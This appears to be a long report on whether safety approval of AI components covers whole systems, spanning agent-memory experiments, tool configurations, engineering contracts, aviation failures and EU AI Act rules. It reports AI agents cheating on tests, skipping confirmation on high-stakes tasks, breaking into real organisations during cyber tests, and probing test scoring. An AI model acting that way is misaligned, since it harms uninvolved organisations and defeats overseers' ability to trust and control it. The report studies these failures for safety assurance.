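*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless sessions could leave behind harmful notes. A user asked an agent to do a minor programming chore, such as deleting an outdated file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a high-stakes task, such as changing payment details, where the agent should have asked the user or run a check first.

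Without memory, two Claude models acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of these sessions. With their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. The notes came from programming but were just as harmful in everyday tasks. The harm arose partly because the agents wrote down more than the user had said, and an AI judge rated 93% of a sample of notes as broader than the original instruction. Loading the raw transcript of the chore, which was an accurate record, still raised the rate to between 10% and 60%. A note's breadth did not consistently predict how much harm followed, so reading the notes cannot replace testing the agent with them.

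Memory also exposed differences between models that had behaved alike. The researchers had agents repair software tests that really were out of date, then gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Without memory, four Claude models cheated in 28% to 30% of runs. After ten repair sessions, Opus 4.8 cheated in 74%, while Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 percentage points. A fifth model, Fable 5, barely changed, from 18% to 19%. A reviewer who tested the first four only without memory would have seen almost no difference in how often they cheated.

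Liang and colleagues mostly tested models from one company, and they designed the high-stakes scenarios to bring out harm. They also loaded a note into each session automatically, while a real product might not retrieve it. Their comparison with memory-free sessions on the same tasks is still important. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which follows agents through long series of tasks, found that agents without memory also got worse, because the tasks changed. An operator who only watched its agent's record over several months could easily blame memory for a decline caused by harder tasks.

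### Consequences: when an error reaches a real system

A tool can make the same mistake more serious without changing what the model can do or is inclined to do. A chatbot that follows instructions planted in a document may write something misleading, but an agent that does the same may run unauthorised code or pass on private data, as Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*.

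In July and August 2026 two leading developers reported tests that had caused damage outside the test environment. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. The company said the tests had been misconfigured, according to the news agency Anadolu. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Testers in such exercises assume that models can attack only the targets set up for them, but these models could reach organisations that had no part in the exercise.

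The other case involved OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published an investigation in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test scored its results.

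In a sealed exercise, testers may have asked the model to break into a target. The same behaviour harms other people once the model can get out of the test environment, and reviewing its weights would not show whether it can. The model still matters, since a better one might have stayed within its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. This is OpenAI's own test of a fault it already knew about, so the results are weak evidence about undiscovered faults.

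### Whether one test at full strength covers later configurations

The firm has a better argument than unchanged weights. Suppose the vendor removed the model's safeguards, gave it a good harness and a wide range of tools, and found that it still could not do a dangerous task. A product with fewer tools and more safeguards should not be able to do it either. If this is right, nobody would have to test every combination of tools.

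Testing a model with a full set of tools can rule out dangerous capability in a later product that offers only some of them. Let C(T) be the best result the model can achieve with a set of tools T, over every possible way of using them. If the product offers only a subset T′ of those tools, C(T′) cannot be higher than C(T), because the model could always have ignored the extra tools. So if C(T) is below the level that counts as dangerous, C(T′) is too.

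In practice, evaluators know only the best result they got, which may be much lower than C(T). Anyone who assumed that the Standard harness showed Astra's full ability would have put its ceiling at 62.7%. Evaluators may also have little time to look for a better result. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with Astra before its release, although at least 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard in the field.

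Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a "safety buffer", so that protective measures take effect before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because it has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, and because the researchers did not know how much several techniques could achieve together.

A new tool falls outside the bound when it supplies something the tested set lacked. If the vendor tested the model with web search and a program for running code, adding a calculator changes very little. Laboratory robots that can make chemicals would fall outside the bound, because tests with search and code could not have shown what the model could do with them. So would a memory that builds up over months, or hundreds of copies of the model working together, if the test included neither. The argument also does not apply to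 a model that can carry out the dangerous task at full strength. Its safety then depends on safeguards, permissions and its tendency to refuse, all of which can vary between configurations.

A tester studying a model's inclinations cannot pick one extreme configuration, such as one with no safeguards and every tool, and assume that the model behaves better in all others. In the memory experiments, notes from users who had asked for kindness made Sonnet 4.6 favour a user's weaker poem in 55% of cases, up from 21%. Notes from users who had asked for rigour made Opus 4.7 find faults in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. No single setting would have brought out both faults. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, pointed out that testing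 whole systems instead of models adds more sources of variation, which makes the results harder to interpret.

How serious the consequences can be depends on what the tool has permission to do. If the firm gave the council's assistant a tool that looks up public holidays, a vendor's test with web search would already cover any added capability, and the tool could not alter a claimant's record. A tool that pays out benefit might require no new skill either, since the assistant already fills in forms. But the assistant could now send money to the wrong person, and the loss would depend on the payment limit, the caseworker's check and whether the council could get the money back, none of which the vendor knows when it tests the model.

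## Whether approvals of the parts add up to approval of the whole

Supporters of component review can accept that a new tool or model version changes how an assistant behaves and still hold that reviewers need to examine only the part that changed. Engineers have a precise version of this argument, which makes clear what it depends on.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

An *assume-guarantee contract* states assumptions about everything around a component and guarantees what the component does whenever those assumptions hold. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that another service supplies valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit.

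Let M be the set of everything the component might do. The component meets its contract if M ⊆ G ∪ Ā, meaning that every behaviour in M either satisfies G or occurs when the contract's assumptions fail (Ā). If the authorisation service sends the wrong limit, the agent can overpay without breaching its contract.

*Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets and gives a rule for combining them. Suppose two components have contracts C and C′, and the whole system must meet a contract C″. If C and C′ together assume no more about the outside world than C″ does, and guarantee at least as much, then any two components that meet C and C′ will together meet C″. Reviewers can therefore analyse the system once, using the contracts, and then check each replacement component only against the contract for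 the part it replaces.

Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, explain why industry wants design contracts. Makers of cars and aircraft buy subsystems from suppliers who use different methods, and problems often appear only when someone puts the subsystems together. Many failures arise because a specification left out the conditions of use, such as how often a neighbouring part fails or which resources the parts share. Writing a contract requires each supplier to state its assumptions and makes clear who is responsible for what.

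The combination rule is a theorem, so the disagreement is about whether real systems meet its conditions. For approvals of the parts to add up to approval of the whole, four premises have to be true:

- Each part has a specification that someone can check.
- The other parts, and the people around them, keep that part's assumptions true.
- The parts affect one another only through the interfaces listed in their contracts.
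- The system's hazards come from parts that fail to meet their specifications.

### Tools, models and people as parts

An ordinary tool can have a specification that programmers can check. The council's tool for amending records might guarantee that it changes only the record named in the request, never sets a payment above a fixed amount, and logs every change. A programmer can test each of these guarantees and may be able to prove some of them.

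A language model is much harder to specify. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that software contracts do not carry over directly to agents because developers instruct agents in ordinary language instead of exact data types, and because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. It proposes a contract that holds with a stated probability. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision* instead writes the contract over the agent's sequence of tool calls, which a program can check exactly. That would cover an assistant that overpays a claimant, but not one that writes a claimant a misleading letter, because the letter may involve no improper tool call.

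Probabilities are also harder to combine than yes-or-no guarantees. Suppose, with invented figures, that the council's model puts another person's data in 1% of drafts, and that the output filter missed 5% of those in its own tests. If the errors are independent, one draft in 2,000 gets past the filter with someone else's data in it. But a new model may leak data in a form the filter never recognises. The rate is then one draft in 100, even though the model still meets its 1% specification and the filter hasn't changed. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tries to calculate the reliability of combined agents without assuming that their errors are independent, which requires measuring the agents together.

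The premise about assumptions is hard to satisfy when some of the parts are people. The firm's approval of the model might assume that a caseworker reads every draft carefully. No specification can make the caseworker do so, and how carefully people read depends partly on the other parts. A caseworker who has seen hundreds of good drafts may start to skim. The assumptions can also become circular. The firm might relax the filter because a caseworker checks every letter, while the caseworker skims because there is a filter. Both can then fail at once without either having broken its contract. Contract theory can handle some circular arguments, but only with an extra condition that has no obvious equivalent for a human check. One such condition is that each part keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than its surroundings keep the assumptions.

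The premise about listed interfaces also fits language models poorly. The council's model receives its system prompt, the retrieved letters, tool descriptions and tool results as one long input, and anything in that input can affect what it does next. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the risks of agents less to individual tool calls than to the way tools, data and context combine, as when one tool's output leads the model to choose another tool. For sensitive data, it favours fixed rules that block dangerous flows completely over filters that only make them less likely. Such a rule could keep everything in a claimant's record from reaching the tool that sends letters to other people. The premise would then hold for that route, but the model's other inputs would still mix.

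In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether updates that are safe separately stay safe together. They studied agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools while the underlying model stays fixed. In their hypothetical example, one update adds Bob to a list of authorised people, and another stores a bank account that authorised people may use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

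For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe in the first three cases and each update alone left it able to do its task. No attacker took part. The table shows how many of these pairs, and of similar sets of three, became unsafe when combined.

| Test | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe sets of three |
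|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

In each unsafe set of three updates, each update had been safe on its own and so had every pair, so a reviewer who tested all the pairs would still have missed the problem.

These results show that separate approval can fail, but not how often it fails in products, which Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate. The 22 failures are closely related, because all the banking requests were versions of one refund calculation and every banking pair included the same new tool. The much lower rate in Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of work, suggests that most pairs of updates do not interact dangerously. Still, the problem is general, because Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that individually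 safe agents can be harmful in combination.

### The hospital chain

A system can become more dangerous even when every part meets its specification. CERRE imagines a hospital where recalibrating the risk scores may weaken the ward alarm. The scores estimate each patient's risk of death or serious complications. The alarm reacts to small changes in high-risk patients but tolerates larger ones in low-risk patients, to spare staff constant false alarms. The recalibration stays within a plan approved along with the scoring system.

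CERRE gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Of 100 patients who deteriorate on the ward, the old version of the scoring system put 70 in the high-risk group, and the new version puts 50 there. Both before and after the update, the alarm catches 95% of deteriorating patients in the high-risk group and 80% of those in the low-risk group.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
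| High-risk group | 70 patients, 3.5 missed | 50 patients, 2.5 missed |
| Low-risk group | 30 patients, 6 missed | 50 patients, 10 missed |
| Total missed | 9.5 | 12.5 |

The alarm misses almost a third more patients, although nobody has changed it and it performs as well as before in each group. The scoring system may have improved. Perhaps the old version overestimated the risk of death for many elderly patients, and the new one correctly moves them to the low-risk group. But the alarm is meant to identify patients who are likely to deteriorate on the ward, which is different from predicting death. The old overestimates happened to make it more sensitive for patients who needed that.

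The table leaves out a possible benefit of the update. With fewer patients in the high-risk group, the ward would probably have fewer false alarms, and staff might respond faster to the real ones. The hospital would have to weigh this benefit against the three extra missed patients, which it can do only if someone measures both.

A supporter of component review would say that the contracts were incomplete. The alarm depended on the mix of patients in each risk group, and its contract should have said so. If the contract had required, for example, that at least 65 of every 100 deteriorating patients be in the high-risk group, checking the new scores against that condition would have exposed the problem without a review of the whole hospital. This is a fair reply, and the condition would be easy to monitor.

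It is hard to know beforehand that the condition matters. The vendor of the scoring system may not know that the alarm exists, and the alarm's vendor tested it with the scores available at the time. The same scores guide the dose of anaesthetic during surgery, and the alarm's output helps to allocate beds, so one recalibration could affect several decisions. CERRE notes that it is unclear where in such a chain a regulator should locate the change, or who among the vendors and the hospital should be responsible for it. Someone has to examine the whole chain at least once to find out which conditions belong in the contracts.

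### Approved parts in cars and aircraft

Car and aircraft makers already reuse approved parts, so component review works to some extent. Their rules still require checks when they put the parts together.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a part before it knows which vehicle will use it. The standard calls this a *safety element out of context*. A chip maker, for example, writes down its assumptions about the future car, such as how quickly the car will switch to a safe state after the chip signals a fault. It then develops and tests the chip on that basis. A carmaker that buys the chip can reuse this work, but has to check that each assumption is true of its vehicle. If one is false, someone has to change the vehicle or the chip and analyse the effects. The carmaker also tests the assembled system.

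ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Automated driving has other hazards, such as a working camera that cannot recognise a pedestrian in low sun, so the industry wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards caused by a function's limits rather than its failure. Carmakers have thus accepted that some hazards do not follow from the failure of a part, which is the last of the four premises. When a language model answers a harmful request, the hazard is closer to a limit of the function than to a malfunction.

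In 2004, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a circular on reusing software components across aircraft projects. The developer of an operating system for aircraft computers, for instance, could obtain a letter from the FAA after a first project and use it to claim credit in later ones. The developer had to tell later users which safety objectives its evidence met fully, partly or not at all, and describe the component's limits and interfaces. The company building the next system had to complete the missing work and test the software on its own hardware. The letter did not approve the software for flight. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, authorities approve software only as part of the aircraft, engine or equipment that contains it.

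Aircraft designers restrict how programs that share a computer can affect one another. The operating system gives each program its own memory and processing time, so that a fault in one cannot disturb the others. Designers can then replace a program with some confidence that the others will run as before. Even so, DO-297, the guidance for these shared computers, has separate acceptance steps for the hardware and software modules, the programs, the assembled system and its installation in the aircraft. The instructions, documents and tool results in a language model's input are not separated in a comparable way.

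The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows that reusing a good part under a false assumption can make a whole system fail. The rocket's navigation units contained software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster, so a number in the software grew too large for the space reserved for it. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. The official inquiry found that the specification for the units did not include the new rocket's flight path. Engineers had also tested the whole system with simulated units instead of the real ones, so those tests could not reveal the fault.

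### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a different problem. Boeing changed a function while the FAA was still reviewing the aircraft. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the control column feel lighter in some steep manoeuvres than certification rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

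In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed. It activated when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. There, a high angle reading from one sensor was enough to activate it, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If the angle still appeared too high after the pilots had corrected the first movement, MCAS could act again.

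The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they were unaware of it. Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents that described the change in detail.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, examined the certification in 2019. It found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents and reached groups that had little contact with one another, so it was difficult for anyone at the FAA to recognise what the function could do. The panel thought the agency would probably have looked harder at MCAS if its technical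 staff had known the details. It recommended that regulators evaluate every change to an aircraft in the context of the whole aircraft.

The safety assessment also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight, so Boeing classed the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing tested this assumption by moving the stabiliser while pilots flew a simulator, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A false reading from that sensor would also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the tests did not show how pilots would cope with all of these at once.

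A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading. The Lion Air sensor was a replacement, and Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated it without noticing. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it.

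The MCAS case is strong evidence against approving parts separately when nobody is responsible for the whole. MCAS largely did what its designers intended when it received a high reading, and the danger came from its combination with a single sensor, the other alerts and the pilots. But component review itself is less clearly to blame. A contract for the original MCAS would have listed the limit of 0.6 degrees, and the change to 2.5 degrees would have breached it. The rules of contracts would then have required people to revisit the assumption about pilots. The assessment failed partly because people did not apply those rules.

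### What a review of the whole can miss

Testing the whole aircraft did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes either. Boeing flew complete aircraft with the new MCAS flight-control software, and the FAA certified the whole design, but nobody tested the combination of a false sensor reading, several alerts and an unprepared crew. A review of an integrated system covers only the situations that reviewers create or think of. OpenAI's tests of the combined GPT-4o update in April 2025 had a similar gap, because none of the tests that could block the release measured sycophancy.

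Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of catching the 43 unsafe pairs in their experiment. Retesting the whole harness after each update missed 12 of them. Such a test can detect a dangerous combination only if one of the test tasks happens to use both updates, and an agent can run for months before a task does. Checking every action before the agent took it left only one failure, but added 80 to 140 seconds to each task. The researchers' own method keeps a map of which updates might interact and checks an action only when a listed combination comes into use. It left three failures and added 20 to 33 seconds. They designed both the method and the experiment, so others will have to confirm the advantage.

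Reviewers cannot test every combination of components because there are too many. If an agent has n stored items of each of three kinds, such as notes, prompts and tools, there are 3n² + n³ ways to choose items from at least two kinds, taking no more than one of each kind. With ten items of each kind, there are 1,300 combinations, and one more note adds another 120. Even in a full review after each update, reviewers would have to choose which combinations to test, and the obvious way to choose is to use what they know about the components.

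Component evidence is also better for finding causes. In the hospital example, a test of the whole chain would show that the alarm now misses 12.5% of deteriorating patients instead of 9.5%, but not why. Separate results for the two risk groups show that the alarm performs as before within each group but patients have moved between groups, so the scoring system is the likely cause. These results also help identify a possible repair. If the alarm caught 86% of deteriorating patients in the low-risk group instead of 80%, the overall miss rate would return to 9.5%, though there would probably be more false alarms.

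The change in the scores would also be easier to detect. Suppose the hospital compared separate groups of deteriorating patients from before and after the update, and wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 1,700 patients in each group to detect the rise in missed cases, but only about 90 in each to detect that the share in the high-risk group had fallen from 70% to 50%. Waiting for convincing results from the whole chain would leave many more patients exposed to the weaker alarm. However, the hospital could act sooner on the scores only if it already knew that this share mattered.

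### Modular safety cases for AI

A safety case can combine both kinds of evidence. Safety engineers have long divided large cases into modules, each with its own claim and evidence. They state explicitly when a module relies on a claim from another module. When someone changes a part, reviewers reopen only that part's module and the modules that rely on it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this idea to AI. It proposes building a full safety case as a network of modules that developers can reuse for different systems, with new claims and evidence each time. It offers patterns for common problems, including systems that keep changing. Developers reuse mainly the structure of the argument. A developer who reuses a module about output filters still has to supply results for its own filter, so this reuse is more limited than an approval that remains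 valid when the part is used in another system.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose starting the safety case from the whole system and the setting where people use it, then placing the evidence about the model inside that larger argument. This is compatible with a modular approach, because a case built from modules can still need a top-level argument that covers the integrated system.

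*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with machines controlled partly by large AI models, describes a research goal of using contracts to limit what must be reviewed after a model is replaced. Reviewers would renew only the affected contracts and the evidence that depended on them, without certifying the whole system again. The paper identifies combining evidence about components into a sound claim about the system as the central scientific problem. According to the paper, existing theory needs to deal better with uncertain perception and with errors that pass from one part to the next. The paper also calls for evidence from use to show when an assumption made during verification no longer holds.

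How much work a modular case would save depends on how many modules rely on the part that changed. If the council's firm replaced the tool that looks up claimants' records with a faster one that returned the same data in the same format, it might have to reopen only one module. If it replaced the model, reviewers would have to reopen nearly the whole case, because the modules on the filter, the caseworkers and the tool limits would all rely on claims about the old model. The filter's results came from the old model's drafts, the caseworkers learned which of its mistakes to look for, and the limits on the tools reflected how it used them.

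## When a change makes an AI system legally new

The EU's AI Act falls between component review and system re-assessment. A provider may keep changing an approved system until a change counts as a *substantial modification*. The Act then treats the result as a new system, and its provider must repeat the conformity assessment. Vendors and their customers therefore need to know which changes count and who has to carry out the new assessment.

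The test applies only to systems that the Act classes as *high-risk*. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Others are used for listed purposes, which include recruitment, education and access to essential public services. The council's assistant would probably be high-risk if it helped to decide who receives housing benefit. If it did only preparatory work, the software firm might be able to claim an exemption. Having a caseworker approve every letter would not be enough, because human involvement does not affect the classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026).

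The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law itself, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mentions late technical standards and delays in setting up national arrangements for assessment.

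### The test step by step

The definition is in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the Act. A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It happens after the provider has put the system on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

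The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An unplanned change can therefore count even if it is technically trivial. For example, the council might need to change only one setting to stop having caseworkers approve routine letters, but doing so would affect human oversight.

Article 43(4) (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the organisation that already uses it. Keeping the altered assistant for its own use would therefore not exempt the council.

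The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own, describe a stricter threshold. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a new assessment is appropriate whenever a change "may affect" compliance, for example a new operating system or software architecture. Article 3 refers to changes that do affect it. Under the article's wording, a provider that replaced a model could test the new one first and start a formal assessment only if the results showed an effect on compliance, whereas under the recital's wording a possible effect would be enough. The provider would need to do some testing even under the more lenient wording, because the experiments on fine-tuning and compression show that a change's effect on safety is hard to predict from its description.

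It is also unclear whether an improvement can make a system legally new. CERRE reads the test broadly, as covering changes that affect how well a system meets the requirements and so alter its risks. A narrower reading would cover only changes that put compliance in doubt.

Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not make it legally new if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of a tool that adapts to users' feedback could set limits on how far the tool's error rates may move. A change beyond those limits could create new risks and fall outside the exemption.

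A new assessment can reuse some earlier work. The AI Act's test builds on older EU product law, and the Commission's guidance on that law, the Blue Guide, lets manufacturers reuse tests and documents on aspects that a modification does not affect. They can also treat software updates as maintenance if the updates do not affect compliance. This is the closest EU law comes to component review, but it saves work only if the manufacturer knows which aspects are unaffected. If the firm fine-tuned its model on the council's letters, it could reasonably reuse its tests of a payment limit that a separate program enforces, but it could not safely reuse its results on harmful requests, even though the letters contain none.

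A customer can take over the provider's duties without meaning to. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a user organisation or other third party becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. So if ending the caseworkers' approval were a substantial modification, the council would be responsible for the new assessment. The original provider would no longer be that system's provider, but it would have to help the council. Since July 2026 the article has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A provider does not have to help if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

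### CERRE's recruitment tool

CERRE applies the definition to a tool that a retailer buys to screen job applications. The vendor assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs. Later the retailer's HR department also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The Act lists promotion as a separate use, and the new data and video analysis could change the tool's performance and risks.

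At the other extreme, fixing a bug that stops the tool from opening certain files would normally count as maintenance. CERRE also describes four changes whose status is debatable.

| Change | For a new assessment | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level retail jobs, and it now affects more people | It still ranks outside applicants, with the same data and functions |
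| HR retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Its performance may shift slightly between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind, and the vendor may have planned for retraining |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied these settings, and the code and training data are the same |
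| The vendor replaces the underlying model | The tool's accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for new model versions |

The vendor's documents largely determine whether the tool can be used for more jobs. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context of use. Choosing a finance director looks like a different purpose if these documents mention only entry-level retail jobs, but not if they refer to job applicants in general. Even with the broader wording, a tool tested only on shop assistants might rank accountants badly. CERRE would assume that moving a system from one listed use to another makes it legally new, but it wants guidance on expansion within a single use.

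Providers can plan for retraining fairly easily because they know what kind of data will arrive. They can set limits beforehand, such as the largest acceptable gap in accuracy between men and women. It is less clear how detailed the plan must be, but a sentence announcing regular retraining is probably not enough. Although the definition requires only that the provider foresaw or planned the change, providers of systems that learn automatically must also have assessed the changes, and it would be odd to hold manual retraining to a lower standard.

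The scoring weights raise a similar problem. The vendor evidently expected customers to use the settings it gave them, but it may have tested only the default ones. If the retailer gave more weight to unbroken employment, candidates who had taken parental leave could drop off the shortlist. The vendor could prevent much of this uncertainty by testing a range of settings and locking any it hasn't tested.

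The case for a new assessment is strongest when the underlying model is replaced. The vendor can plan how it will test a future model, but it cannot know the results in advance, and a more accurate model may still treat some groups of candidates worse. The vendor remains the provider, so the duty would not pass to the retailer. The vendor may not have chosen the change if its tool calls the model by a general name rather than a specific version, but the definition has no exception for changes that somebody else makes. Article 25 requires the vendor and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs, and they could include notice of new versions in that agreement.

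Vendors can influence all four cases through the scope of the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work and costs more at first than a narrow one, but it reduces the chance that the vendor, or a customer who alters the tool, will have to arrange another after a later change.

CERRE points out that a regulator could treat an A/B test on real users, like OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update, as either development work or use of the modified system. The Act generally exempts development work before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can run real-world tests under a separate procedure, which requires a test plan, registration and participants' informed consent.

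Official guidance could settle some of these disputes. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96* sets no deadline. CERRE described them as forthcoming in mid-2026, and there was no sign of a published version by early October. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, not which changes count as substantial modifications. CERRE suggests borrowing from the EU's guidance on medical software, which combines a flowchart with examples of significant and minor changes. It also recommends the method in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in a very similar way. Under that draft, manufacturers consider whether an update allows new kinds of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more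 serious.

### A general assistant without a baseline

The test for a substantial modification compares the changed system with the version that underwent a conformity assessment. A general-purpose assistant has usually had no such assessment, because its provider did not offer it for a high-risk use. The legal question is then whether someone has changed its purpose.

A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on an AI assistant clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes nothing inside the assistant. The position is less clear if a company offers the assistant to all its staff, and the HR department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates while people still do the ranking. CERRE leaves this case open. Hacker and Holweg consider a similar case in *The regulation of fine-tuning* and argue that a company becomes a provider as soon as its HR department runs a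 few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if staff check the result by hand. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. A high threshold, though, would let companies screen candidates informally with an assistant that nobody had assessed for that purpose.

Agent functions make the problem harder. Suppose the provider adds tools and planning to the assistant, and a manager asks the assistant to fill a warehouse vacancy. It finds the applications in the company's files, ranks them and invites five people to interview. A tool built for this would be high-risk, but nobody set up the assistant for recruitment. Responsibility could lie with the provider that added the functions or with the company that connected the assistant to its files. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because it depends on somebody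 modifying the system's intended purpose, whereas the assistant took up recruitment while carrying out a broader task.

The Commission's draft guidelines on classification partly answer this. They would require connected systems and agents to be assessed as a whole if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, which in principle could also cover chains of separate products like the hospital's. A provider whose system suits many contexts would have to describe them all, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Such rules could make the assistant high-risk and so require a first assessment. But if it is not classified as high-risk, its provider can add tools without any new conformity assessment, even though the experiments with tools found large changes in how often models refuse harmful requests.

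### Who becomes the provider of a fine-tuned model

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. Model providers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, and providers of the most capable models have further duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who has these duties after someone else fine-tunes the model. Hacker and Holweg argue that whoever fine-tunes a model must be able to become its provider. Otherwise someone could train a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would be responsible for the result under the model rules, since the original developer did not make the change and might not know about it.

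Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is the amount of computing used for the modification, with a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the new provider's duties cover only its own modification, for example documenting the data it added. Purely internal use is generally exempt, unless the model is essential to a service for others, affects people's rights or poses a systemic risk.

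Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near the threshold. The computing needed to train a standard language model is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change N, so its share of the original computing is about the ratio of the two values of D. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vendor trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. The council's firm then fine-tunes it on 5,000 letters of 400 tokens each and goes through them three times:

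- The firm processes 5,000 × 400 × 3 = 6 million tokens, or 0.00004% of the original training.
- To reach one-third, it would have to process 5 trillion tokens, more than 800,000 times as many.

Small fine-tunes can still greatly affect safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of one model's refusals. Conversely, a company that trained a model on trillions of tokens in a neglected language would cross the threshold even if careful tests found no new danger.

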